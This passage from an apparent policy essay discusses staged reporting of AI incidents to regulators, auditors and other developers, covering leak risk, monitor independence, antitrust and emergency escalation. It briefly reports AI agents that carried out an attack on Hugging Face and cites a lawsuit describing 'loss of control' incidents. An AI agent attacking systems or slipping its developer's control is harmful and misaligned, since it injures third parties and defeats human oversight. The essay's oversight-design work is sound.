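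On day 90, the regulator asks what each omission still protects. The group abandoned the addresses months ago, so the developer publishes them, which lets other companies search their old logs for past break-ins. The developer also has to disclose that a reviewer dismissed an early alert, which is embarrassing but doesn't reveal what triggered the alert. It dates the alert only as "more than two weeks" before the accounts closed, because the exact date could help the group identify the signal. The shipping company asks to remain anonymous, and the regulator agrees.

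But staff still catch other groups through shared cards, so the regulator lets the developer withhold that detail until the next review, on day 270. The public report says that the developer has withheld "one method of linking accounts", that the auditor has seen it, and that it doesn't change the auditor's conclusions.

For the purchasing agent's pump, the developer could move much faster and publish the cause as soon as engineers had fixed it.

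### Would it work?

Sharing a document with more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With three recipients, it is about 3%. The other developers in the example therefore get addresses, which soon stop being useful, and not the card. The regulator can also record who opens each file, which might deter a leak or help trace one. But an official leaked FinCEN's reports despite the threat of prison, so the developer should assume that any signal will eventually leak and look for a second one before that happens.

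The monitor may also become too friendly with the company it checks. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. METR has said that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The design would be stronger if the regulator appointed the monitor, paid it from a fee on all developers and replaced it every few years. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. These measures would not solve the shortage of people with the right skills, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to.

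A company could still call something a security risk when it wants to protect its reputation. Under this design, the auditor and the regulator see the information anyway, so the label keeps it only from the public, and only until the next review. A company also has a legal reason to keep quiet. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Lawyers may respond by advising other companies to write down less. A safe harbour could help if it covered what a company reports promptly but not what it hides. Kolt and colleagues also suggest giving other developers reports without the company's name, although they admit that readers can sometimes guess it.

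Sharing data this way would burden small developers more than large ones. If an auditor spends 20 minutes on each case, a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, whether the company closed 3,000 cases or three million. A company with 30 closed cases could show the auditor all of them, and several small companies could share an auditor. Exempting small companies completely would be risky, because they can run agents with access to other people's money. Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power can't account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the place where it works are better guides to risk. They also want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. When customers run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer has no logs to share.

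Antitrust law is a concern because competitors would be exchanging information. They can reduce the risk by sharing only safety information, leaving out prices, product plans and release dates, and sending it through a neutral body. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the existing agreement among Frontier Model Forum members as narrowly limited to national security and public safety, but says the details of its use are unclear. Developers should also decide separately whether to close an account, since a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. If only contributors received warnings, a small competitor with nothing to report could also complain that larger companies had shut it out. The regulator could avoid this by giving urgent warnings to everyone who needs them. A clear legal exemption would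 be better than relying on the 2015 Act, which may expire and probably doesn't cover a case like the pump.

Some incidents would be over before the second stage began. The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include the theft of model weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer that first sees such an event usually can't see the damage it does elsewhere, so by the time anyone has proof of harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

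For these events, the developer should skip the stages and call everyone who can help contain the damage, starting with the regulator and the companies under attack. It would tell each of them whatever they needed to act, even detection details, and record what it told whom. The auditor could check afterwards whether the emergency was real. The developer would need the telephone numbers ready in advance. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert the federal government.

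Staged sharing can also miss slow incidents. A manipulation campaign might leave a few harmless-looking conversations with each of five developers, so no developer would have anything to report. Gomez and Machado think that finding such patterns requires shared definitions and data from several providers. The regulator could look for these patterns by sending the same summary-only question to every developer. But in some of the cases they studied, state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them.
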